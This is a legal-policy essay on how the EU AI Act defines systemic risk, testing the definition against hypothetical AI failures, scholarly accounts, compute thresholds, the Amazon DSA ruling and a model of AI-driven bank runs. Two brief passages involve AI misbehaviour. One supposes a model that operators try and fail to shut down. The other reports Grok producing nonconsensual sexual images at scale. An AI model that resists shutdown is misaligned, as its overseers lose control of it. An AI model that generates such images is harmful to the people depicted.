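In case A, a developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and a steelmaker uses software built on the model to run a furnace. The software gets the temperature wrong and the furnace explodes. Sixty workers die and the steelworks closes for a year. Other steelmakers replace the lost output, and no other sector suffers noticeably.

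In case B, a developer trains a model using 10^24 operations, a tenth of the legal threshold. The model misreads dates on 29 February. Other firms have built it into 300 tools for hospitals, banks and courts, and on that day all 300 go wrong. Patients miss treatment, payments fail and courts lose track of deadlines.

| Definition | Case A: the steelworks | Case B: the 300 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Scott | No, because one part fails | Yes, if most banks, for example, use the tools |
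| OECD | No, unless society depends on this steelworks | Yes, if vital services stop |
| Renn and colleagues (2017) | No | No, because the harm is not global |
| Liu and Renn | No | Probably, because the harm crosses sectors |
| IRGC | No, because nothing spreads | Only if the first failures cause others |
| UNDRR (2019) | No, because the wider system keeps working | Yes, if nobody was tracking the shared model |
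| Sillmann and colleagues | No | Yes, if the failures cascade |
| Article 3(65) | Possibly | No, unless the model matches the most advanced ones |
| The Code | Possibly, by the same test | Does not apply unless the model has systemic risk |

Under most of the older definitions, case A is not a systemic risk. The sixty deaths are a catastrophe for the families and the town, but the steel industry keeps working. Renn and his colleagues excluded industrial accidents from systemic risk in 2017.

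The Act classifies both models and risks, so case A raises two legal questions. The first is whether the model has systemic risk. It has passed 10^25 operations, so it does unless the provider rebuts the presumption, and the duties in Article 55 apply before any accident happens. The second is whether an explosion of this kind is a systemic risk. Recital 110 mentions major accidents, and the harm to safety is plain. But if a much weaker model would have made the same mistake, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk must also be able to spread. A fault in the model that could affect furnaces across Europe might meet this condition even though only one has exploded, but a fault in how one steelworks installed the software would not. In either case, the provider would probably have to report the deaths as a serious incident.

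A small change to the facts would bring the accident closer to the Code's specified risks. If the software had released toxic gas from a chemical plant, the provider would have to consider whether the model had enabled a chemical accident. If the operators had tried to shut the model down and failed, the accident could be a loss of control.

Case B fits some of the older accounts better than others. It clearly involves a correlated failure, since all the tools share one flaw. It less clearly involves contagion, because the date makes the tools fail together and the failure of a hospital's tool does not cause a court's to fail. On a strict reading of the IRGC's definition, the risk becomes systemic only through later effects, such as missed payments that bankrupt other firms. Liu and Renn's definition fits better because the harm crosses from one sector to another, although a flaw that affects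 300 tools at once need not involve a tipping point. The UN's analysts would also ask how vulnerable the users were. A hospital that still kept paper records might lose an hour, while one without them might have to cancel operations.

Case B meets the conditions in Article 3(65) that one might expect to be hardest to meet. The harm affects health and the economy, and it spreads along the value chain as the text describes. Case B fails the capabilities condition because the model that produced the harm was well below the most advanced ones, and a better model might not have made the mistake. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, fear that a computing threshold may overlook this sort of model.

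The Commission could still designate the model in case B under Annex XIII if it found that the model's impact was equivalent to that of the most capable models. The presumption based on business users would not help, because it requires 10,000 registered business users and the 300 tools come from at most 300 firms. The hospitals, banks and courts would not necessarily count, because they are customers of the toolmakers.

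The cases would have come out differently under the draft of 28 November 2023. Its computing threshold of 10^26 would not have covered the model in case A. The Council of the European Union had also proposed that a model with at least 10,000 business users be presumed to have a significant impact and enter the category regardless of how much computation its developer had used. The draft would have automatically covered the model in case B if it had that many business users. By 6 December the negotiators had removed this automatic rule, and the number of business users became one of the criteria that the Commission weighs when it designates a model.

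## The case that the Act left out the system

The model in case B disrupted hospitals, banks and courts on a single day, yet it falls outside the Act's definition because more advanced models existed. Hacker and colleagues attribute results like this to a mistake in the Act's concept of systemic risk. For decades, research on systemic risk, especially in finance, has concentrated on how the parts of a system affect one another. Hacker and colleagues argue that a definition based only on how advanced a single model is contradicts that research.

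In the hypothetical bank run, an inspector who had graded the bank's skill at lending would have learned little about the danger from a rumour and a forced sale. A model's benchmark score likewise doesn't show how many hospitals rely on it or what other software acts on its answers. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), AI systems that work in closed environments probably pose less severe risks than those with many links to other systems. If so, a model that is nearly harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another.

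Keller, Pereira and Pires, in *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, examined the Act as the Commission first proposed it and concluded that its "high risk" category left out the systemic risk that AI could create in finance. For example, if a hundred investment funds each ran a trading program that was harmless on its own, and all the programs sold shares at the same signal, reviewing each program's purpose would not reveal the danger. Lawmakers later added a definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3(65), but tied it to models.

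Comparisons of the Act with the older concept come mostly from lawyers, who take their account of that concept from the OECD, Renn and the IRGC.

### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria for a systemic risk: scale, collective harm, irreversibility and complexity. Scale means that the harm reaches a large part of a system. Collective harm is more than the sum of individual losses. If forged documents mislead ten judges, ten people may lose their cases, but if judges stop trusting documents altogether, the courts work less well for everyone. Complexity means that interactions make the outcome at least partly unpredictable. Their main example is interconnection, which allows failures to cascade.

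They also distinguish four levels at which AI can create such a risk:

- *A single model.* Many organisations depend on one model, so a bias in it affects hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.
- *Several models.* Models with similar training data or designs fail together or react to one another, as when trading programs all sell in a falling market.
- *A model and a platform.* A platform spreads what a model produces. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale.
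- *A model and an institution.* A police force, bank or public authority builds a model into its decisions. If biased records lead a model to send more patrols to one district, the patrols make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the bias.

The levels are more useful for finding a risk than the criteria are, because they show an analyst which connections to examine. Only the first level concerns a single model, and even there the danger depends on how many organisations use it. Testing the model alone would miss most of what matters at the other three levels.

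### What "specific" means

Article 3(65) covers only risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of that phrase. If the kind of danger must be specific to those capabilities, very little qualifies, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If the phrase refers to the amount of danger, a risk qualifies when it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. If it includes any capability these models have, even ordinary text generation, almost anything they do wrong could qualify.

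Hacker and colleagues prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the law compares amounts of danger. Their conclusion fits the Act's general definition of risk, and Recital 110 says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The AI Office's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as more than generic text or image generation.

In a hypothetical case, an older model gives a malicious user a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a chemical weapon, and the most advanced model gives the same user a 1 in 100 chance. The tenfold increase makes this risk specific to the advanced model. Both models also give dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 200 answers. That advice may injure far more people than the weapon would, but the risk is the same in both models, so it is not systemic in the legal sense. Hacker and colleagues object that a risk can be very high in absolute terms and still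 fail this test.

The comparison also changes over time. In an early draft from September 2025, Hacker and colleagues argued that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, could lose its status when better models appear, even if the same people still use it for the same tasks. Its developer might meanwhile spend less on monitoring it and fixing its security flaws, so the duties could lapse just as the danger grew. The draft proposed a fairly stable standard, such as the most advanced models of August 2024, but the AI Office's guidelines reject a fixed level.

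The computing threshold reduces this problem because the computation used to train a model does not shrink when competitors improve. But a provider could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is no longer among the best.

### Three test cases

Hacker and colleagues applied the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and their own framework to discrimination, environmental damage and hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements that a model produces, often in a confident tone. The Digital Services Act's duties on systemic risk apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, however simple their technology is.

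| | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Hacker and colleagues' framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination at scale | Yes, the law refers to it | Yes, in their view, despite mixed evidence | Yes, unless the incidents are isolated |
| Hallucinations | Yes, when they affect elections or personal rights on a very large platform or search engine | Doubtful | Generally yes, unless the errors are isolated |
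| Environmental damage | Yes, in their view, through its effects on health and rights | Yes, in their view | Yes |

For discrimination, it is hard to show that the risk is greater in advanced models, because the studies that Hacker and colleagues cite conflict. Some found that further training can reduce explicit bias in larger models, while another found that implicit bias grew with model size in two well-known families. Hacker and colleagues argue that the risk is still greater because people use advanced models for more tasks and trust them more, so the same bias does more harm. For the required effect on the EU's market, they point to workers whom employers wrongly reject and borrowers whom banks wrongly refuse.

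This argument is about how widely a model is used. A mediocre model that comes with a popular office program may screen more job applicants than the best model does. If discrimination is systemic because a model is widely used, the risk does not seem specific to high-impact capabilities.

Hallucinations fit the AI Act's definition of systemic risk least well because they tend to become rarer as models improve. In one study that Hacker and colleagues cite, researchers asked chatbots for references for medical reviews. The hallucination rate was 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 (2022) and 29 per cent for GPT-4 (2023). A provider could argue that hallucinations cannot be specific to the newest models because older models hallucinate more.

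Hacker and colleagues see one possible way around this. An advanced model may present false information more convincingly, with sources that look genuine. If it makes half as many errors but readers are three times as likely to act on each one, the expected harm is one and a half times as large. Hacker and colleagues offer no evidence that readers react this way, and they call the argument "a narrow road" at best. The Code lists hallucination as a possible source of systemic risk, so providers who sign it must consider the problem, but the resulting risk must still meet the legal definition.

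The argument on environmental damage is the least convincing. Hacker and colleagues point out that the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water, and that climate damage harms the European economy. But the emissions come from the computation, not from the model's capabilities. Training an equally capable model with half the electricity would produce lower emissions. According to the 2025 draft, data centres of all kinds account for around 1.5 per cent of global electricity demand. Climate change is a systemic risk under most of the older accounts, but it does not follow that every source of emissions, such as a cement works, is one too.

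By Hacker and colleagues' own account, then, the AI Act covers two of the three cases. This is hard to reconcile with their abstract, which lists large-scale discrimination among the risks that both EU laws overlook. Their main objection concerns interaction between models, yet none of the cases depends on it. The example of the hundred trading programs would have tested that objection better.

The Digital Services Act's success in all three cases is also weak evidence that it defines systemic risk well. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) describes the law's risk provisions as extremely broad in scope and the values they protect as vaguely defined. A law this broad and vague will cover most test cases, including ones that involve no system in the older sense.

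### Harm from inside and outside

Hacker and colleagues find the legal concept too narrow, but Carey argues that in one respect it is much wider than the financial one. Systemic risk in finance arises inside the financial system. The Act covers internal failures, such as those in a rail network, but also harm that arises when models interact with society. Models may weaken democratic processes or deepen inequality even when they all work as their developers intended.

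Carey draws the contrast too sharply. Hacker and colleagues note that the shocks that set off a financial crisis can come from inside or outside the system. The earthquakes in the OECD's account and the hurricanes in the UN's also come from outside, rather than from a failure in a chip factory or a hospital. In these accounts, the risk is systemic because the damage spreads through the system's own connections, wherever the first shock comes from.

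The distinction therefore applies better to how harm spreads than to where it starts. A chatbot that persuades millions of people not to vote can distort an election even if none of them influences anyone else. The Act can cover this harm if it meets the other conditions, but an analyst of contagion would find nothing to trace. The classification also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If the voters, the newspapers and the chatbot all count as one system, and people repeat the chatbot's claims to one another, the harm is an internal cascade.

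### The gap between a model and a system

The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems. A model turns inputs into predictions, text or other outputs, and a system adds the components that let people use the model, such as a website and connections to other software. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, attributes this separation to the late addition of general-purpose models to the Act.

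Carey argues that this leaves a gap, because a model cannot do harm until someone builds it into a system. The model's provider must assess systemic risks, but a company that builds a product on the model has mainly transparency duties, such as marking content as AI-generated, unless the product is classed as high-risk. The Act therefore places most of the duties at the stage where the risk is still potential.

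A hypothetical news service uses an advanced model to write local news summaries for 20 million readers, and one week it gives many of them the wrong date for an election. The model's provider tested the model without knowing which local sources the service would feed it. The service knew its sources and readers but had no duty to look for systemic risk. Both companies could have met all their obligations under the Act and still missed the problem.

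A system built on a model with systemic risk does not necessarily inherit that risk, although Carey suggests that it does. A spelling checker that can only return corrected words will not help anyone make a weapon, even if the model behind it could. This is another reason to examine systems, since their design determines which of a model's capabilities reach the public. Carey accepts that heavier duties on companies that build systems could overburden small firms and scatter responsibility for managing the risk.

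Carey also argues that the definition undermines the legal certainty the Act is meant to provide, because the definition relies on comparisons with earlier models and leaves providers to work out much of its content.

### Where the four criteria come from

Hacker and colleagues say their criteria emerge from existing definitions of systemic risk, and list seven of these in an appendix. At least five describe harm that spreads from one part or system to others. None mentions irreversibility, although they say the definitions emphasise it. In the 2025 draft, they promised twenty definitions but listed ten, two of which were nearly identical but credited to different authors.

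Irreversibility appears in the older literature. The IRGC used the Aral Sea to illustrate it, and Renn's tipping points imply it. But the appendix contains no definition from the IRGC, and it quotes Renn and his co-authors' older list of attributes rather than their discussion of tipping points. Hacker and colleagues therefore had good reasons to select this criterion, but they did not derive it from the definitions they collected.

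Any such list is selective because experts disagree. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for treating systemic risk as a stable concept when it is still contested. This dispute also weakens the claim that the Act contradicts an established body of research. The Act does contradict the common emphasis on interaction. But Hacker and colleagues give interaction surprisingly little weight in their own framework, where interconnection is only an example of complexity. They also do not specify whether a risk must meet all four criteria, or to what degree.

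The criteria exclude some harms. Hacker and colleagues leave out isolated errors, such as a wrong birthday, and even serious harm to one person, as when ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. The criteria would probably exclude the explosion in case A, which harmed one steelworks, and include the failure of the 300 tools in case B.

It is less clear that they would exclude a common, large-scale harm without contagion. The 2025 draft tested weapons and cybersecurity as well as the three later cases, and all five risks qualified. Car accidents, the OECD's example of a risk that is not systemic, kill about 20,000 people a year in the EU, so the harm is both large in scale and irreversible. One could add that fear of traffic changes how whole towns live, and that accidents result from complex interactions between roads, vehicles and habits. Only a firm requirement that one failure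 lead to others would clearly exclude car accidents.

Without that requirement, the category grows quickly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk, Kasirzadeh and others, interpreted the Act's term as large-scale threats to entire societies or economies. It drew on 86 papers to identify 13 categories of systemic risk, from environmental harm and discrimination to loss of control, and 50 contributing sources.

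### What Annex XIII and the Code already cover

Annex XIII and the Code of Practice answer part of the objection. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if it has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This seems to cover a less capable model that many people depend on.

Hacker and colleagues interpret the Act more strictly. They argue that a model belongs in the category only if it also poses a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65), which must be specific to high-impact capabilities. On that view, the Commission could not designate the model in case B, however many hospitals used it. But this interpretation would give the words "or an impact" little effect, so a court might well prefer a looser one.

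For the most advanced models, EU rules touch on all four of Hacker and colleagues' levels. The value-chain condition covers the first level, and the Code lists interactions with other models and access to critical infrastructure among possible sources of risk.

Recital 118 presumes that, for models built into very large platforms, a company has met its risk-management duties under the AI Act if it has met the corresponding duties under the Digital Services Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. *AI Act and DSA* treats this exception as crucial, because an assessment of a platform may miss dangers that come from the model itself. Hacker and colleagues want a joint assessment, since a platform's recommendations can turn an occasional harmful output into one that millions of people see.

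Institutions such as police forces, employers and lenders come under the postponed rules for high-risk systems, which assess one system at a time. These assessments may reveal that one lender's program is biased, but not that most lenders have bought programs with the same bias.

The objection is therefore strongest for widely used models below the frontier and for groups of models from different companies. It applies more to the definition in Article 3(65) than to the Code, which addresses connections, but only for models already classified as having systemic risk.

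To show that less advanced models can do serious harm, Hacker and colleagues cite the strong example of image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures of others. They also cite repeated failures of old AI in banking, but the title of their source describes generative AI as a tool for finding the causes of failures in old banking systems, not as the cause.

Their main proposal is to separate the definition of systemic risk from the question of which providers have duties under Article 55, which the Act combines. They would remove the references to the most advanced models and to the EU's market from the definition. The Digital Services Act has no such market condition, although it rests on the same treaty clause. But they accept that lawmakers may restrict the duties to models above a computing threshold, to spare small companies or to keep the rule simple. The model in case B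 could then legally count as posing a systemic risk while its provider still had no duty to look for it.

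## The case for a narrower legal term

The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A law with penalties of that size has to make clear in advance which firms it covers, what makes it apply to them and what they must do. Risk scholars wanted to understand how systems fail and did not need to settle these questions, so a legislature that copied one of their definitions into a statute would have struggled to enforce it.

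No single author appears to make this argument in full. It is reconstructed here from the Commission's reasons, a court judgment on the Digital Services Act and the work of researchers who defend computing thresholds.

### What the older accounts leave open

A statute must specify who has to comply with it. To prevent another chip shortage like the one after Taiwan's 1999 earthquake, a legislator could put duties on the grid operator, the chip makers or the wholesalers who hoarded. The OECD's definition, which depends only on what the damage affects, gives no reason to choose one over another. The AI Act puts its systemic-risk duties on the provider.

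Officials and firms must also be able to check, before any harm occurs, whether the duties apply. In the simple cascade model, the danger depended on R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Nobody can measure R for a whole economy in advance, and it changes as people react, so it would be impractical as a legal threshold for when a company must notify the Commission.

Finally, a single firm must be able to perform the duties. The UN advises reducing vulnerability, for example by strengthening power grids, which a software company cannot do. A provider can test its own model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

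Some of the scholars never meant to supply a legal test. Renn and his colleagues worked from family resemblances, and the UN briefing note recommends a toolbox of methods over a single definition. That is reasonable for researchers, but a company that faces a fine needs to know whether the term covers its case.

The argument shows that lawmakers had to add something to the scholarly concept. It doesn't yet show that they had to leave interconnection out.

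### A figure known before training

According to Recital 111, one reason for using training computation is that the figure is available before people know what a model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add practical reasons. Many firms have to work out whether the law covers them, so the conditions should be "simple to check". Training computation also combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in a single number. The Commission gives these reasons for a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which it uses as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, but they apply equally to the threshold of 10^25. It concedes that training computation is an imperfect proxy for capabilities.

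Engineers often estimate the number of operations needed for training as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a typical model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the result. A firm that plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens will need about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so it knows before training starts that the model will pass the threshold.

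Under the guidelines, providers should make such an estimate before the main training run, so the two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin before training does. A provider that disputes the classification can submit forecasts of the model's benchmark scores, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safety measures, which in the Commission's view help to manage the risk but do not show that the model never posed one.

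Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of this kind of trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that training computation tracks capabilities, costs little to calculate and is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts it generally gets a weaker model. Outsiders, such as the companies that supply the computing power, can verify it. It also tracks spending, so the burden falls on well-funded firms.

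Heim and Koessler also acknowledge the limits of a training-computation threshold. It may capture some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend the threshold only as an initial filter to help regulators choose which models to examine. Closer evaluation should then determine what safety measures a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position, calling training computation a "very imperfect proxy for risk" but approving of the way the EU uses it.

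Using a threshold as a filter can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones, but the Act has a remedy for each mistake. Providers can rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below it. This makes the defence of the threshold fairly strong, although it depends on the Commission using its power to designate.

Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the computation. Developers have since begun to use far more computation in later stages, such as training models to reason by trial and error. The Act's broader count includes those stages, and on this detail it now looks like the better choice.

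### Forty-five million users

Under the Digital Services Act, designation depends on the number of users instead. In 2023 the Commission designated Amazon's online store a very large online platform because it had passed the threshold of 45 million monthly users, and Amazon challenged the rule before the General Court (2025).

Amazon relied on the banking sense of systemic risk. It argued that financial institutions pose systemic risks because their businesses are interconnected, whereas marketplaces do not depend on one another and trouble at one does not spread to the others. The court replied that the law concerns risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, rather than risks that arise because marketplaces belong to a "system", and that independent companies can cause such risks too.

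Amazon also wanted the Commission to judge each platform by qualitative criteria. The Commission had considered this when drafting the law, but decided that case-by-case assessment would create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. The court accepted that the delay and cost counted against Amazon's proposal, which gives some support to the practical case for a simple trigger. But the court would have struck the rule down only if it was "manifestly inappropriate", so upholding the user count doesn't show that it is the best choice.

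A simple count of users can also miss some risks. Suppose 4 million of a country's 5 million people use the same local platform. The platform could greatly affect the country's elections, yet it has less than a tenth of the users needed to reach the threshold. When Amazon raised this sort of case, the court answered that such platforms are less likely to pose systemic risks at EU level. The OECD would have reached a different result, because it compared the size of a disaster with the size of the society it strikes.

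Neither law's trigger measures interconnection, but the user count comes closer. It counts connections between a platform and its users, and on a social network those users are also connected to each other. Training computation is the same whether a model has 100 million users or none. Still, a user count treats all connections alike, so a hospital that relies on a service for diagnoses may count no more than a teenager who uses it for entertainment.

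The Commission's research centre has published a proposal to use both kinds of trigger. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) point out that Recital 111 allows this because it refers to models with high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the market due to their reach. They propose that larger providers report their monthly user numbers. They worry mainly about bias. A model that slightly favours one side of a political question may barely affect any one person, but the effects add up over millions of conversations, even if the model is not especially advanced. Röttger and colleagues expect these harms to be less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but think they are almost certainly happening already.

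The proposal leaves out models used in critical settings such as health care, infrastructure and finance. Risk scholars care most about connections to such settings, and counting users will not reveal them.

Timing may explain why the AI Act nonetheless starts with computation rather than user numbers. A platform's power to do harm grows with its audience, so regulators can wait until the audience is large. But a model that could help someone build a weapon might do its damage through one of its first users, and, as Heim and Koessler note, nobody can count users before release. They suggest that user numbers could supplement a computing threshold, to catch the most widely used models.

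Bank regulation, however, shows that a checkable trigger can include interconnection. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, identifies "global systemically important banks" with a score that has five equally weighted parts, including size and interconnectedness. It calculates interconnectedness largely from what a bank and other financial firms owe each other. No comparable accounts exist for AI models, so the drafters could not have copied this method in 2023. But lawmakers could require firms to report which hospitals, banks and public bodies rely on a model. The practical argument is therefore good evidence that computation was a sensible place to start, but weaker evidence that the law can never measure connections.

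### One regulatory approach in two laws

Palumbo treats the Digital Services Act and the AI Act as two versions of a single regulatory approach, distinct from the rest of the EU's risk-based law. Both laws select a small group of companies and require them to assess and reduce large-scale risks to society under the Commission's direct supervision. To show that the two laws share a concept of systemic risk, Palumbo compares them on three points:

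| | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Palumbo's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected interests | A list that includes fundamental rights, elections, public security and public health | Five interests, the last of which is "society as a whole" | Both are open-ended in practice |
| Territory | Risks "in the Union" | Impact on the "Union market" | Possibly no real difference |
| How the risk spreads | Through a platform's large audience | Through a model's capabilities and reach, and along the value chain | Different routes, but similar harm to society |

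The comparison of protected interests is already in doubt. Palumbo finished the article before the Amazon judgment, and suggests in a later commentary that the Digital Services Act's list may be exhaustive after all, because the court mentioned only the risks on it. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, replies that the court mentioned those risks because they were relevant to the case, and did not decide whether the list is exhaustive. Stanescu's reading is safer, since the case did not depend on whether other risks might count.

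Palumbo also asks whether a systemic risk differs from an ordinary one, and finds two meanings of "systemic". The risk could come *from* a system, such as a large platform or an AI model, or it could be a risk *to* a system, damaging something society shares as well as harming individuals. Palumbo accepts both meanings but gives more weight to the second. Companies already had to consider how ordinary risks spread through their products, so the law would not have needed a new category if only the origin mattered.

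A chatbot that gives one reader a poor summary of a local news story misinforms that reader. But if millions of people read such summaries and stop buying newspapers, local papers may close, and even people who have never used the chatbot lose a source of news. On Palumbo's account, the closures are the kind of harm that justifies a separate legal category.

This brings the legal term closer to the scholarly one than the wording of Article 3(65) suggests. But it is an interpretation, and Palumbo admits that it lacks a method. There is no unified theory of how digital technology endangers social systems, and no agreed way to tell when harm to individuals becomes harm to a system. A provider could not use the distinction to decide whether a particular risk falls under the Act.

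### The trigger and the word

Practical reasons can justify a narrow trigger without justifying the word "systemic". Heim and Koessler defend a filter for models that deserve a closer look, but the AI Act calls every model the filter catches a model "with systemic risk" unless its provider proves otherwise. The American executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, also used a computing threshold (10^26 operations) but called the models above it "dual-use foundation models". The AI Act could have used either that name or the Council's earlier label, "high-impact" models, with the same threshold and duties.

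The Amazon judgment shows how far the word "systemic" has moved from its older meaning. If a marketplace sells an illegal phone charger to a million households, and each charger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire, about 100 homes will burn, independently of one another, and an insurer can plan for that. Risk scholarship would call this a conventional risk. Under the Digital Services Act it could be systemic, because the law covers the sale of illegal products and the marketplace reaches so many people. The law professor Irene Kamara told Courthouse News that the court's reading "focuses on who may be harmed" and not on whether platforms form a system.

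Stanescu partly defends the word. The judgment dropped interconnection from the definition, but the style of supervision still resembles that of financial law. In both fields, lawmakers single out firms large enough to do great damage and supervise them before anything goes wrong, and the courts give lawmakers wide latitude. Palumbo sees a sharper separation from finance and welcomes it, because platforms and banks pose such different risks.

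Stanescu and Palumbo disagree less than it seems, since Stanescu is comparing methods of supervision and Palumbo is discussing the meaning of a word. Stanescu's defence explains why lawmakers might have borrowed a term from finance, but it does not make the term accurate, because many laws impose stricter duties on large or dangerous firms in advance. Regulators can inspect chemical plants, for example, without calling their risks systemic.

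The mismatch gave Amazon an argument that the court had to spend time rejecting, and the provider of an AI model could try a similar one. The Amazon judgment would not settle such a case, because the AI Act has its own definition, which requires that the harm can spread along the value chain.

### Who decides what harms society

The AI Act sets a precise computing threshold for who must assess systemic risks, but it defines much less clearly what they must assess. "Society as a whole" has no settled legal meaning, and people disagree about what a healthy public debate looks like. Palumbo therefore calls the providers' task "quasi-regulatory": private companies weigh political values against one another, as legislatures usually do, while the Commission supervises and influences their choices.

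Palumbo (2026), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, argues that this conflicts with the EU's treaties. The argument begins with *Meroni*, a 1958 case about powers over a scrap metal scheme that the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had given to private bodies. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined tasks, which judges can review by objective criteria, but not a wide power to make policy. In a 2012 case about rules that let border guards stop ships and detain the people on board, the court added that only the legislature can make some decisions to interfere with fundamental rights.

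Palumbo sees the same problem in the management of systemic risk. No objective test measures how much a falsehood harms public debate, and a company's judgment of that harm largely determines what the law achieves. The company may also restrict other people's rights. For example, a platform could delete a false but lawful post, show it to fewer people, label it or leave it alone, and the law does not clearly require any one of these.

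Palumbo acknowledges that the concern is stronger for platforms than for AI models. A chatbot that withholds instructions for making nerve gas restricts access to information, but hardly anyone regards that as a contested political choice. Its role is much closer to a platform's when it decides which claims about immigration are too misleading to repeat. Even then, it is uncertain whether *Meroni* applies, because that case concerned bodies that exercised delegated public power. A provider is managing the risks of its own product, and many providers restricted their chatbots' answers before any law required it. Palumbo notes that the EU's courts have never ruled on this question for risk-based laws. In the Amazon case, a trade association complained that the duties were vague, but the General Court considered only whether vague duties could still help to protect consumers.

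Some vagueness may be useful. AlgorithmWatch's *A Dual Track Approach to Systemic Risks ensures flexibility and transparency* (2025) argues that researchers will never fully agree on how to measure something like election interference. If the law prescribed one method, companies might work to improve their scores without making anyone safer. This is a good reason to leave methods open, but it does not settle who should choose the values the methods serve.

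The scholarly concept would not have solved this problem. Renn and his colleagues left it to the people affected to decide which outcomes are catastrophic, and a statute that did the same would have given companies at least as much discretion. The constitutional concern therefore supports an even narrower law, in which the legislature itself names the dangers. The four risks specified in advance in the Code of Practice come closer to this, but independent experts drafted the Code, and companies choose whether to sign it. If the legislature wrote those risks into Article 3(65) as a closed list, it would make the political choice itself, though it might then have to amend the Act whenever a new kind of danger appeared.

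## Whether large-scale harm comes from the model or its connections

A list of dangers from advanced models is a good basis for a law only if most large-scale harm comes from what those models can do. If it comes instead from many organisations depending on the same model, or on models that fail in the same way, a law based on capabilities will miss much of it. The evidence so far suggests that capabilities and connections often multiply each other's effects. But that evidence is thin, consisting mostly of theory, expert judgement and tests on exam-style questions, with very few records of actual harm.

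### A run with AI traders

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024, revised May 2025) gives the most explicit theory. It uses a "global game", a type of model in which each player has imperfect information and must guess what the others will do. Economists have used such models to study currency crises.

The players are traders, some of them AI programs. After a shock, each trader either stays or runs, by selling assets or withdrawing money. A trader who runs gets nothing, while one who stays pays c and receives b only if there is no crisis. A crisis happens if the share of traders who run reaches θ, the resilience of the system.

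Each trader sees only a blurred signal of θ. The trader whose signal leaves the choice evenly balanced has no idea how many others will run, and so treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For this trader the chance of avoiding a crisis is θ, and staying is worth bθ − c on average. That is zero when

θ = c/b.

The system collapses whenever its resilience is below this threshold. If c is 40 and b is 100, for example, the threshold is 0.4.

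Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI traders to have better information than human ones. Better information leaves the threshold unchanged but makes runs all-or-nothing. Suppose each trader's signal can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error equally likely. Half the traders then run when resilience is 0.38, just below the threshold, and 30 per cent run when it is 0.42, just above. If the maximum error is 0.01, everyone runs at 0.38 and nobody runs at 0.42.

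AI traders also tend to rely on the same information, because they buy data from the same few vendors and often have similar designs. In the model, when a shared signal is precise enough compared with the private ones, the same level of resilience can lead to two outcomes. Everyone runs if everyone expects a run, and otherwise everyone stays. Common data also removes the buyers who would have slowed a crisis. When people disagree about a shock, some buy while others sell, but traders who reach the same conclusion at the same moment all want to sell.

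Speed adds a reason to go first, since early sellers get better prices. To represent it, Danielsson and Uthemann assume that a human who tries to run succeeds with probability p, while an AI program always succeeds. If μ is the share of AI traders, the threshold becomes

θ = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

With c/b at 0.4 and p at 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 when all the traders are human, 0.3 when half are AI programs, and 0.4 when all are. A market with a resilience of 0.25 would therefore survive a panic if all its traders were human but collapse if half were programs.

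This equation does not include time. "Speed" in it means a better chance of getting out, so the prediction that crises will take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks comes from the verbal argument about going first. The assumption that AI programs always get out is also doubtful in a market where all of them are selling. Better private information counteracts the effect of common data, because two outcomes become possible only when the shared signal is precise relative to the private ones. Danielsson and Uthemann do not establish which effect is stronger.

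The result relevant to the dispute over the Act is that AI raises the threshold by (c/b) × μ × (1 − p), a product of how many traders use AI and how large an advantage it gives them. If either is zero, AI adds nothing to the danger. The advantage is over humans, not other AI models, so a specialised trading program far from the frontier could have it. In that respect, the theory fits the older concept of systemic risk better than the definition in Article 3(65).

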